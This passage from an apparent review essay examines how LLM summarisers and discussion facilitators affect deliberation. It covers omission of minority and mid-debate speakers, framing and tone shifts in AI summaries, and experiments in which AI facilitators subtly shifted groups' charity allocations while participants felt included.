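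The researchers rescaled an eight-point range to run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale the human raters used, and a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3. The tariff gap is slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores.

The automatic judge is the main weakness of the study. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM tested as a judge. Even so, it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the human ratings ($0.48^2 \approx 0.23$). Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of scores, but systematic errors would not. The judge may, for example, give low scores to any unusual opinion, however well the summary covers it. The comparison with random groups cannot rule this out, because most of the opinions in those groups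 were not unusual.

The summaries were rated by a separate group, not by the people who wrote the 3,000 opinions, so nobody was asked whether a summary had done justice to their own contribution. We should also expect some gap between minority and majority even when a summary is fair. If a view held by one person in ten gets a tenth of the space, the people who hold it will find less of their own thinking there than members of the majority will. The direction of the result is credible because it holds for every model and under both definitions of a minority. The size of the gap and how much of it is unfair are much less certain.

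### Who goes missing from a parliamentary debate

In a parliament, a summary has to show who said what as well as which views came up. Cunningham and colleagues took 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official translations exist. Five models summarised them: GPT-5, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and two smaller open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. The researchers then applied their test, reconstructing each speech from the summary. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged them accurate and complete 96% of the time.

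The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate poorly. Claude's summaries represented early speakers best, while those by Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented the last speakers best and left out many of the middle speakers altogether. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 imply a score of about 0.46 for the opening speaker and 0.18 for someone halfway through. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias, with corresponding scores of about 0.50 and 0.42.

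Language mattered too, though less than speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues grouped languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much text the models had learned from. The summaries represented speakers of languages with fewer articles less faithfully, even when the models worked from official English translations. The researchers suggest that these translations may have lost information, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. This finding is less certain than the one about speaking order, because the sample had few speeches in the smallest languages and the software that compares texts is less reliable in them.

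The Claude summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties, and so did Phi-4's after the researchers reduced its bias towards late speakers. The summaries differed mainly in how much of each speech they included, and much less in whether they distorted it. A right-of-centre member checking a summary might find every line about her accurate and not notice that it included more of her opponents' arguments. The analysis controlled for speaking order but not for the length or clarity of the speeches, so part of the gap may come from how members of different parties speak.

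Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the bias from speaking order. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding a definition of fairness to the instructions for GPT-3.5 slightly reduced the share of unfair summaries of election tweets, from 73% to 67%.

Breaking the task into steps worked better. In Cunningham and colleagues' most elaborate version, the model first summarises each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and writes the overall summary from these. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the implied score for a speaker halfway through the debate from 0.18 to 0.26, but lowered the opening speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. The method made coverage of speakers more even, but it did not remove the differences between languages or parties.

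### When the order of the input matters

The chair who held back an option until the final vote used the order of decisions. An organiser who pastes forty emails into an LLM also chooses an order for them, usually without thinking about it. The evidence on whether that order matters is mixed.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model wrote a short neutral overview of each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, though position accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Position had no reliable effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

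Zhu and colleagues' own test does not support their abstract's warning that summaries may be sensitive to input order. They had GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarise the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on two questions, and scored how well the summaries represented opinions at each position in the list. The scores varied without a consistent trend.

These results are compatible with the parliamentary ones. In a list of a thousand short opinions, many people make the same point, so if the model neglects the opinion at position 500, a similar one elsewhere may still get the point into the summary. Parliamentary minutes have to include each member by name, so one member's speech can't make up for the loss of another's. Order should therefore matter more for minutes than for a summary of anonymous comments. However, a point that only one commenter makes is as easily lost as a speech, and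 an average over a thousand opinions would hide the loss.

### How human note-takers compare

Human summarisers leave things out too, so a council considering buying a summarising tool needs to know whether the tool would do worse than its staff. The closest thing to a fair comparison on public submissions is a trial that Amazon Web Services ran in early 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator. Meta's Llama 2 model and the regulator's staff summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and Riotact (2024) reported that both had identical instructions. The model did worse on every criterion, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* recounts that reviewers felt the model's summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and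 context. A summary of Mrs Okafor's submission might lose her intensity and reasons in the same way. But the model was much weaker than current ones, and the task focused on references to the regulator, so the trial did little to test whether each submitter's view was fairly represented.

Zhang and colleagues found that human summaries can represent groups less evenly than a model's. They compared existing human summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews with new ones by GPT-3.5. When they matched texts word by word, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon reviews under-represented at least one group of reviewers, compared with 68% of the model's. For Yelp, the figures were 68% and 21%. When they matched texts another way, the model did slightly worse than the human writers on both sets of reviews. The human summaries already existed, so their writers had not worked to the same instructions as the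 model. Writing reviews is also different from deliberating.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares LLM statements with Swiss parties' press releases on 12 projects that went to a popular vote. The LLM statements generally covered more of the range of views within a party. However, the raters were AI agents that simulated lawmakers using legislative records. Parties also have little reason to publicise their internal disagreements in press releases.

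No published study seems to have given trained note-takers and a current model the same citizens' discussion and counted whose views each left out. Without such a study, nobody can say with much confidence whether LLMs omit more views than people do. Human note-takers may also lose concentration in the middle of a long debate.

### Omission without a motive

Bachrach and Baratz worried about people who kept issues off the agenda because open debate might hurt them. Nothing in these studies suggests that a developer wanted to silence the middle speakers in a debate or people with unusual opinions. But the omissions are selective in that they follow a pattern. Random omissions would affect everyone about equally over many consultations, whereas a model that regularly gives less room to minority views makes the same people repeat themselves each time.

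Some theorists of power would regard the pattern as enough to show bias. Bachrach and Baratz drew on the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who held that any form of organisation brings some conflicts into politics and keeps others out. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that such a bias can persist without anyone consciously choosing it. On their view, a council that routinely relies on one kind of summary has a biased procedure even if everyone involved means well.

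These theorists were mostly concerned with biases that protect people who already have power, and the LLM results only partly fit that concern. Poor coverage of smaller languages would add to a disadvantage their speakers already have in a large parliament. Members who speak in the middle of a debate have no common interest, so the bias against them favours no side unless the rules regularly give those slots to, say, the smaller parties. The better coverage of left-of-centre parties does favour a side, but those parties may not be in power.

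A motive can also come later. An organiser who learns that a model neglects the middle of a long document can put an opponent's submission there. An organiser who knows about the problem and does nothing is closer to the chair who noticed that the repair was missing from her summary and kept quiet.

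## Framing: how the wording and placing of a summary move readers

A summary that gives every view fair space can still sway readers through its wording. The chair in the block of flats quoted £2 a week for the new lift, which was the same cost as £1,000 per flat, or £40,000 in all. Any resident could have done the sum, but people tend to react to the figure they are shown.

### One choice in two wordings

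The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of framing in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although in both versions it meant that 200 people would live and 400 would die.

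Researchers call this equivalence framing because the two wordings are logically equivalent. People who saw the second version chose differently without having any extra facts. However, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can itself be informative. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer that it was. Similarly, a resident might take "£2 a week" as a hint that the chair thinks the price is small. Such inferences are less reliable when an AI mediator writes the summary, because residents will probably assume that an emphasis on the stairs came from their neighbours when it may have come from the model.

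In political disputes, each side usually stresses a different consideration rather than describing the same option in different words. This is called emphasis framing. In 1997, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the rally. Both considerations were relevant, and neither report needed to include anything false.

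For that reason, emphasis framing is harder to call manipulation. The political scientist James Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence and found isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens mostly use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner". A resident who considers her elderly neighbours for the first time has learned something. Emphasis bypasses her judgement when it crowds out other considerations she would have cared about, such as the cost. Whether it does so depends largely on what else she hears.

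### When discussion cancels a frame

Druckman and Nelson tested this in 2003 with articles about a proposal to limit political donations in the United States. One article stressed free speech, which the limits might restrict, and the other stressed the influence of special interests, which the limits might reduce. The articles moved opinions in the expected directions among participants who didn't talk to anyone before answering. Other participants first discussed the proposal in small groups. The framing effect persisted when everyone in the group had read the same article, but disappeared when members had read different ones. Even among people whom the articles had influenced, the effect faded within about ten days.

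In 2004 Druckman reported a similar result for equivalence frames, including a version of the disease problem. The effect weakened when people talked in mixed groups and when they saw the opposite wording.

Only the mixed groups had members who had just read the other case and could put it to the rest. Talking alone was evidently not enough, since the groups that had all read one article talked too. Ordinary political disagreement probably wasn't enough either. The articles were assigned at random, so people in those groups should have differed in their politics about as much as people in the mixed ones.

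Dennis Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that a frame's influence also depends on the frames competing with it. They showed people different combinations of frames about a plan to limit urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, but a strong frame outweighed a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often.

Rival frames therefore have to reach the group in a form strong enough to compete. A summary can mention a rival option without giving people a reason to choose it, as in "Some residents would prefer a repair." The sentence "A repair would cost £4,000 instead of £40,000" includes a reason. A check that only looked at which options the summary mentioned would pass both sentences.

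### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

Search engines now often print an AI-written summary among their results, so researchers can test how one framing affects readers when competing framings appear on the same page. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,004 American adults, with the main hypotheses registered in advance. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed twelve results in random order: four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it from the twelve results, under instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

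Participants then used six-point scales to rate the product or practice, their own intentions (such as how likely they were to drink raw milk) and a related policy. The table shows the average shift towards the summary's side, compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
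|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.38 points (0.25) | 0.40 points (0.27) |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 points (0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (0.23) |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is modest. If the answers follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. But somebody who chooses the slant of a summary can make a larger difference, because the two groups of readers moved in opposite directions and their attitudes ended up about 0.77 points apart, or half a standard deviation.

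When Xu and colleagues directly compared the effects of warnings and reassurance on policy support, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.097). Their data therefore don't establish that warnings affect policy views while reassurance does not. Participants found the summaries about harms more useful than the others, but didn't trust them more.

Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but most of the evidence for this came from the summaries about harms, where the extra shift was about a quarter of a point. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. An organiser could weaken a slanted summary somewhat by moving it down the page, but should not expect this to neutralise it.

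The page already contained everything in the summary, as well as the case for the other side. Participants in the control group spent about as long reading as everyone else. Yet the rival results did not cancel the summary's effect. Perhaps readers treated the summary as a conclusion about the whole page and the results as the material behind it. In Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, by contrast, the rival case came from a person who could answer back. The summary's lasting effect is a reason to doubt that linking to the original comments would make a council's slanted summary harmless, even if people glance at them.

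The summaries about benefits had more effect on participants who said they knew little about the topic, though they reported this after seeing the page, which may have affected their answers. Participants who trusted AI more also moved further on several measures. Citizens' assemblies often recruit people with no special knowledge of the issue, so their members may be more susceptible than the average reader.

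The experimenters wrote the slant into their instructions, so the results show how readers respond to a slanted summary but not how often search engines produce one. The study also did not compare the summaries with one written by a person, so the text might have worked just as well without an AI label. Participants typically finished the study in under five minutes and gave their opinions straight after reading. If these effects fade as quickly as those in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, they matter most when people vote soon after reading, as members of an assembly may do at the end of a session.

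### Changes of tone that nobody asked for

LLMs often change the tone of what they summarise without being asked to. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave four models 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews to summarise. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases on average, and in 22% to 26% of cases for news interviews.

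Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. Fewer than 1% of the news summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. Between 9% and 13% turned a negative interview neutral, while 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative, so the models removed a negative tone somewhat more often than they added one.

A change in sentiment label is only a rough sign that a summary has changed the framing. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer praises a tablet's apps and low price, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it, disappointed. The review was labelled neutral and its summary negative, though the summary arguably reflected the customer's final view. The measure can also miss a real shift in framing. If forty emails about the cost of a lift became a summary about access for the elderly, the tone might not change.

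The experiment does show that instructions have a limited effect on tone. When Alessa and colleagues told one of the models to preserve sentiment and avoid framing bias, the rate at which it changed the tone fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on the interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on the reviews. All four models were small or dated (the best known was GPT-3.5), so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

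The best evidence on tools that people use now comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and used each browser's own summary button to produce 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 then rated the articles and summaries for political slant, including in framing and tone.

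On average, 31% of slanted articles received a less slanted summary, and only 3% of neutral articles received a slanted one. The summaries reduced anger more often, in 56% of the articles that expressed it. They reduced fear in 21% of the articles that expressed it, but introduced it into 12% of those that did not.

These figures support the researchers' conclusion that the browsers reduce political bias, but about seven in ten slanted articles kept their slant when summarised. The share of neutral texts rose from 61% of the articles to 75% of Edge's summaries, but only to 63% of Comet's. Rating errors probably exaggerate the reduction. GPT-5.2, which rated the texts, agreed with a human rater on slant in 80% of a small sample. If it wrongly labels a neutral article as slanted and then correctly labels the summary as neutral, the pair counts as a reduction in bias.

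The summaries also toned down coverage of the two parties unevenly. Across the three browsers, 41% of articles favourable to Republicans received a more neutral summary, compared with 23% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. Counts published by Xia and colleagues show how this affected the overall balance.

| | Original articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
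|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 470 | 717 | 652 |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 3,371 | 3,569 | 3,391 |
| Hostile for each favourable | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 630 | 714 | 624 |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 1,437 | 1,664 | 1,599 |
| Hostile for each favourable | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Someone who read only Edge's summaries would see fewer attacks on Republicans than a reader of the articles, but seven attacks for every favourable piece instead of five. Whether that is fairer to Republicans depends on whether one measures the amount of hostility or its ratio to praise. Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from how the articles express their stances. If journalists convey praise through adjectives and hostility through the events they report, a summariser that strips out adjectives will remove more of the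 praise, even if it treats both parties the same way.

### Whether a calmer text is a neutral one

Suppose an elderly resident writes, "I have been a prisoner on the fifth floor since March, and nobody has answered my three letters." The summary reads, "One resident raised concerns about accessibility." It leaves out the resident's anger and the reasons for it, which are the length of the wait and the unanswered letters. Someone deciding between a new lift and another year's delay would find the delay easier to accept after reading the summary.

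Toning down is a frame in this sense, since it makes an event seem less urgent. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that journalists' choices of emphasis and emotional tone can show readers how important or urgent an event is. Some also argue that an open slant makes it easier to see where a journalist stands. A summary in an even tone removes that clue but usually leaves the slant in place.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young raised a similar objection to deliberation among people. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that a norm of calm speech lets people in a meeting dismiss others who are angry or speak in a less educated style. A summariser that applies the norm evenly can still affect some people more than others. Residents who would rather wait have little to be angry about, so their emails lose less when the model removes anger from every email.

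On the other hand, readers may be more receptive to a calmer text. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* with headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. In the first experiment, an LLM replaced emotive words in opinion headlines with milder synonyms. This made no difference to how much 179 Republican readers trusted the headlines, how complete they found them or how willing they were to consider the view presented. In the second, the LLM reframed the issue itself. Conservatives found the reframed headlines more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against the change.

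So changing the vocabulary may matter less than Young's argument suggests, and changing the frame may help one side listen to the other. But readers may trust a headline without understanding the grievance it describes. A version of the resident's email that her opponents find reasonable might leave out much of what she was asking of them.

Feroz and Kunst also had six LLMs simulate the human readers. The LLMs responded clearly to the milder synonyms, which had no effect on the human readers. This is a reason for caution about the browser audit, which had no human readers and used an LLM to rate most of the political and emotional changes. Some of the differences the LLM detected may be too slight for people to notice.

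A summary can keep an even tone and still report how strongly someone feels: "One resident has been unable to leave the fifth floor since March and is angry that three letters went unanswered." This takes a few more words, but it lets the other residents judge whether the anger is reasonable.

### One summary for the whole room

In the experiments on discussion, groups resisted a frame when their members had come across different ones. When members had read a single article, discussion did not weaken the frame's effect. Residents who have talked to different neighbours before a meeting are roughly like the first groups. If all forty prepare by reading the same summary, they are more like the second. A chair who frames the question aloud also influences residents, but they may have heard it put differently elsewhere.

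The comparison is imperfect because residents still know what they wrote themselves, and members of a citizens' assembly hear from experts who disagree. These sources of rival frames work less well when the summary omits a minority's reasons, or when participants never talk to one another, as in the Habermas Machine's procedure. A human secretary's minutes would also give everyone the same frame, so the danger comes from sharing one account, whoever writes it. AI makes this more common because organisers can now afford a summary at every stage, and many separate groups may get theirs from the same model.

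Framing effects carry over from human speakers to AI mediators. A slanted summary modestly shifts readers' attitudes, even when the opposing case is on the same page. It is reasonable to infer a loss of competition between frames from the older experiments, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Feroz and Kunst had people discuss what they had read. A direct test would repeat Druckman and Nelson's design with AI summaries, giving some groups one summary and others two with different emphases, and compare their opinions after discussion.

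## Moderation: steering a discussion while it runs

Unlike a written summary, a moderator can adapt to a discussion as it happens, by encouraging one resident to say more, cutting another short or moving on when an awkward question comes up. An LLM in this role may post several messages in five minutes, most of which look procedural.

### What a moderator controls

Suppose the residents discuss the broken lift in a group chat. The moderator can choose whether to invite Mrs Okafor to speak. If she suggests a repair, the moderator can repeat the idea so that everyone reads it twice, or let it scroll out of sight. The moderator could then ask "What would a repair cost?" or "How should we pay for the new lift?", and the second question assumes that the group has already decided to replace the lift. Once the moderator announces that everyone agrees, anyone with doubts has to reopen a matter that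 seems settled. On many platforms, moderators can also delete a comment or suggest a different wording.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process interventions, which add structure by, for example, keeping time or encouraging everyone to contribute, from content interventions, which bring in the facilitator's own judgement or new information. People usually expect a neutral moderator to keep to process, but a moderator who does so can still affect the result. For example, if only Mrs Okafor knows that a repair is possible, the decision may depend on whether anyone asks her.

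Deliberative theorists long paid little attention to this power. In *Following From the Front* (2012), the political theorist Alfred Moore calls facilitation a "black box" in their work. The theorists wanted to remove obstacles to what Habermas called the "unforced force" of the better argument. But a facilitator also has to start the discussion, guide it and cut it short when the group needs to decide, which is hard to reconcile with that ideal. In *Opening the black box*, an interview about facilitation, Oliver Escobar says that much of the theory was too abstract, or too concerned with whole political systems, to examine front-line practice closely.

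Leaving a discussion unmoderated is not neutral, because the most confident speakers then tend to choose the questions and announce what has been agreed.

### Human moderators who take a side

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested whether human moderators could influence a group with a real decision to make. A class of 107 students was going to vote on its own writing and exam requirements. Before the vote, the students talked in groups of about five, each with a moderator. The researchers randomly chose some moderators to stay neutral and others to make a few remarks in favour of one option. These remarks significantly affected the students' attitudes and behaviour.

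Spada and Vreeland were concerned about development projects and participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. An interest group that won over the moderators could hijack the process without silencing anyone.

One class provides only about twenty discussion groups, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size. Its moderators also took a side deliberately. To judge a supposedly neutral AI moderator, one would want to know how far neutral human moderators shift decisions by accident, which this design could not measure.

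### Dividing real money with an AI facilitator

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested AI facilitators that had no side to take. They asked people, working online in groups of three, to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, each person privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split with the group by text for up to five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. Groups whose members ended up closer to agreement had more influence on the final payout, so they had a reason to seek consensus.

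The first study involved 204 people in 68 groups. An LLM facilitated every discussion, and the groups used a different model in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three models had the same short instruction to help the group explore the options and move towards an exact split.

The second study involved 675 people in 225 groups. Each group had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini, in random order. In one of the Gemini rounds, it was instructed to summarise people's views and point out common themes. In the other, it monitored the chat for six problems, such as one person dominating or members ignoring each other's reasons, and usually responded with a question. Most often, it checked whether a group that had agreed quickly really did agree. In both rounds, Gemini was instructed to be neutral and not to introduce ideas of its own.

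Parisi and colleagues scored the agreement within each group from 0 to 100. Discussion raised the score by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the questioning one. The differences were not statistically significant. There was little room for a facilitator to help, because groups reached high agreement without one. The median score was about 50 before discussion. Afterwards, groups without a facilitator had a median of 91 in the first round and 100 in the later rounds.

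The facilitators did not measurably increase agreement, but they seem to have changed what some groups agreed on. The clearest case was the Global Fund for Women, a charity that supports women-led organisations. Its average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one, than in discussions without a facilitator. If a council split £100,000 among three causes in this way, the larger shift would cost one of them £5,500. Gemini's instructions did not favour or oppose any charity.

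Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size to detect changes in agreement. Their analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and they had not estimated in advance how many groups it would need. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons to make, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. The evidence for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, because the reported p < 0.001 would pass even a threshold adjusted for 18 comparisons (0.05/18, or about 0.003). However, group members influence one another, so the test overstated the certainty if it treated the three people in each group as independent. Only about 75 groups discussed this charity under each condition. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with this prediction registered in advance.

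Groups with Gemini in the first study also gave more to an animal charity than unfacilitated groups did. This evidence is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated rounds, so the comparison uses groups from the second study.

### How repeating a number could change the result

Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators influenced groups by repeating splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A split that a facilitator repeats could have more influence than a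 random number, because the group may take it as a serious proposal.

In one of the published transcripts, a group with Gemini had to divide money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One member suggested giving 40% to each animal charity and 20% to the orphans. Another had given the orphans nothing but was willing to change. Gemini repeated both splits, and the first member offered to go along with the second. Gemini then proposed 50/50/0, asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, and checked with the members until all accepted. It announced a unanimous consensus less than three minutes into the discussion, with about two minutes left. All three members preferred animals, so they might have reached the same result alone. But Gemini turned one person's tentative figure into the group's proposal and described any alternative as symbolic.

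In another transcript, GPT-5 mini offered three ready-made splits before anyone had suggested a figure, and one participant replied "option b". The model later averaged the members' figures and encouraged small changes rather than large ones. In its last calculation, it entered 40% for a rainforest charity when one participant had just written 20%. The averages should have been 14% for the rainforest, not 21%, and 52% for aid to Sudan, not 45%. Time ran out a few seconds later, so the error may not have affected the final choices. Parisi and colleagues selected these transcripts to illustrate different patterns, so the transcripts do not show how common such errors are.

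Anchoring is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the fall in donations to the Global Fund for Women. The summarising facilitator had more reason to repeat proposals, yet the questioning facilitator produced the larger shift. The difference between the two shifts may be due to chance. Anchors would also raise a charity's share as often as they lowered it, unless most of the unusual proposals went in the same direction.

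Requests for reasons could have had an effect of their own. One participant, in a group without a facilitator, was reluctant to fund the women's charity because its purpose seemed "too vague". A facilitator who keeps asking people for reasons might bring out more doubts of this kind, which would hurt charities whose work is hard to picture. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the facilitator repeat randomly chosen proposals, without asking for reasons, and checking whether the final splits moved towards those proposals.

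### The "illusion of inclusion"

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator. Those who did mentioned inclusiveness 196 times when explaining why, more often than structure (141) or useful questions (134). But the transcripts do not show that people took part more equally with one. The table gives averages for each discussion. Inequality is the variance in how many messages the three members sent, so a lower figure means a more even discussion.

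| Facilitator | Members' messages | Members' words | Inequality | Facilitator's messages | Facilitator's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.4 | 122 | 2.51 | 2.0 | 226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3 | 116 | 1.75 | 6.1 | 539 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 100 | 2.07 | 5.1 | 579 |
| **Second study** | | | | | |
| None | 15.0 | 134 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarising | 14.0 | 128 | 2.39 | 4.3 | 186 |
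| Questioning | 14.0 | 132 | 2.14 | 3.9 | 120 |

In the second study, members sent about one fewer message when they had a facilitator, and the small differences in inequality were well within the margin of error. After each round, participants rated how heard they had felt, averaging 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one.

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The facilitators acknowledged people's points, summarised them and replied to individuals, which made the process feel inclusive without changing who spoke. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote about 85% of the words in its discussions. Participants still preferred it and Gemini to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much.

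"Illusion" may be too strong a word. Without a facilitator, each member sent about five messages, and the variance implies a typical spread of only one and a half, so a facilitator could not have made participation much more even. Message counts also don't show whether anyone listened. A quiet member may have gained a real say in the decision if the facilitator repeated their only proposal. But if the anchoring explanation is right, the same repetition can give an unusual proposal more weight than the reasons for it justify.

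Parisi and colleagues add that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators shifted donations. The evidence for this is thin, because the surveys after each round did not ask about trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator. It is safer to conclude that participants' preferences did not reveal the shift. A council that judged an AI moderator by a satisfaction survey would not detect such a shift either.

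### Facilitators that brought out more arguments and facts

Other experiments have found clearer benefits. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot that introduces arguments a group has missed. They first asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare, and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Groups of four or five people then discussed the topic online for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted one of the missing arguments, beginning "Have you considered".

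In the first of two experiments (1,786 participants), groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second (2,611 participants), groups raised an average of 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator, 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator and 15.4 without it. These are increases of about 8% to 13%. The bot introduced up to three arguments per discussion, so participants may have taken up some of those, though this would still expose the group to more of the debate.

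The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people whose discussion it moderated rated that discussion as less representative of different perspectives, although more perspectives came up. Almost the opposite happened in the charity study, where people praised the inclusiveness of facilitators that had not made participation more equal. In both cases, people's impressions did not match what happened in the discussion.

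When the bot carried no AI label, its messages had more effect under the name "Alex (Moderator)" than under "Alex". The title may have given the messages authority, although the platform also highlighted the moderator's messages in orange.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Everyone had some of the same facts about the candidates, but each member also had private facts. Each member's own set pointed to a different candidate, and the group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task. Groups often fail at it because they spend too much time on the facts that everyone already has.

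An LLM monitored the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging agreement. It did not know which candidate was best. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. When the LLM wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the result was the same when it wrote to members privately. Groups that received public messages also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator.

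This is a large improvement, though with so few groups the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The improvement is also hard to interpret because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Some of the gain may therefore have come from two members who already leaned towards the best candidate persuading a third who would otherwise have held out.

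Alsobay and colleagues found no such improvement in a similar task, in which 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. They compared groups with no facilitator, a single message encouraging people to share information, a human facilitator and an LLM (GPT-4o). The LLM increased how much information members shared, mainly by getting the least active to contribute more. Neither the human nor the LLM significantly improved the decisions. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about professionals. GPT-4o also posted every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed it, whereas the LLM in the hiring experiment posted only when another model judged that a message would be useful. The hiring experiment's smaller groups, better timing or newer model could explain the different results.

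In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), an LLM analysed transcripts of facilitated discussions and participants' feedback, then wrote and revised its own rules for facilitation. Some of the final 53 rules favoured asking one person a single question over using numerical templates that could anchor a group's decision. With these rules, an LLM facilitator used 29% fewer words than with instructions written by people, and participants reported less friction. The two versions ran in separate studies with different participants, so other differences between the studies may have contributed.

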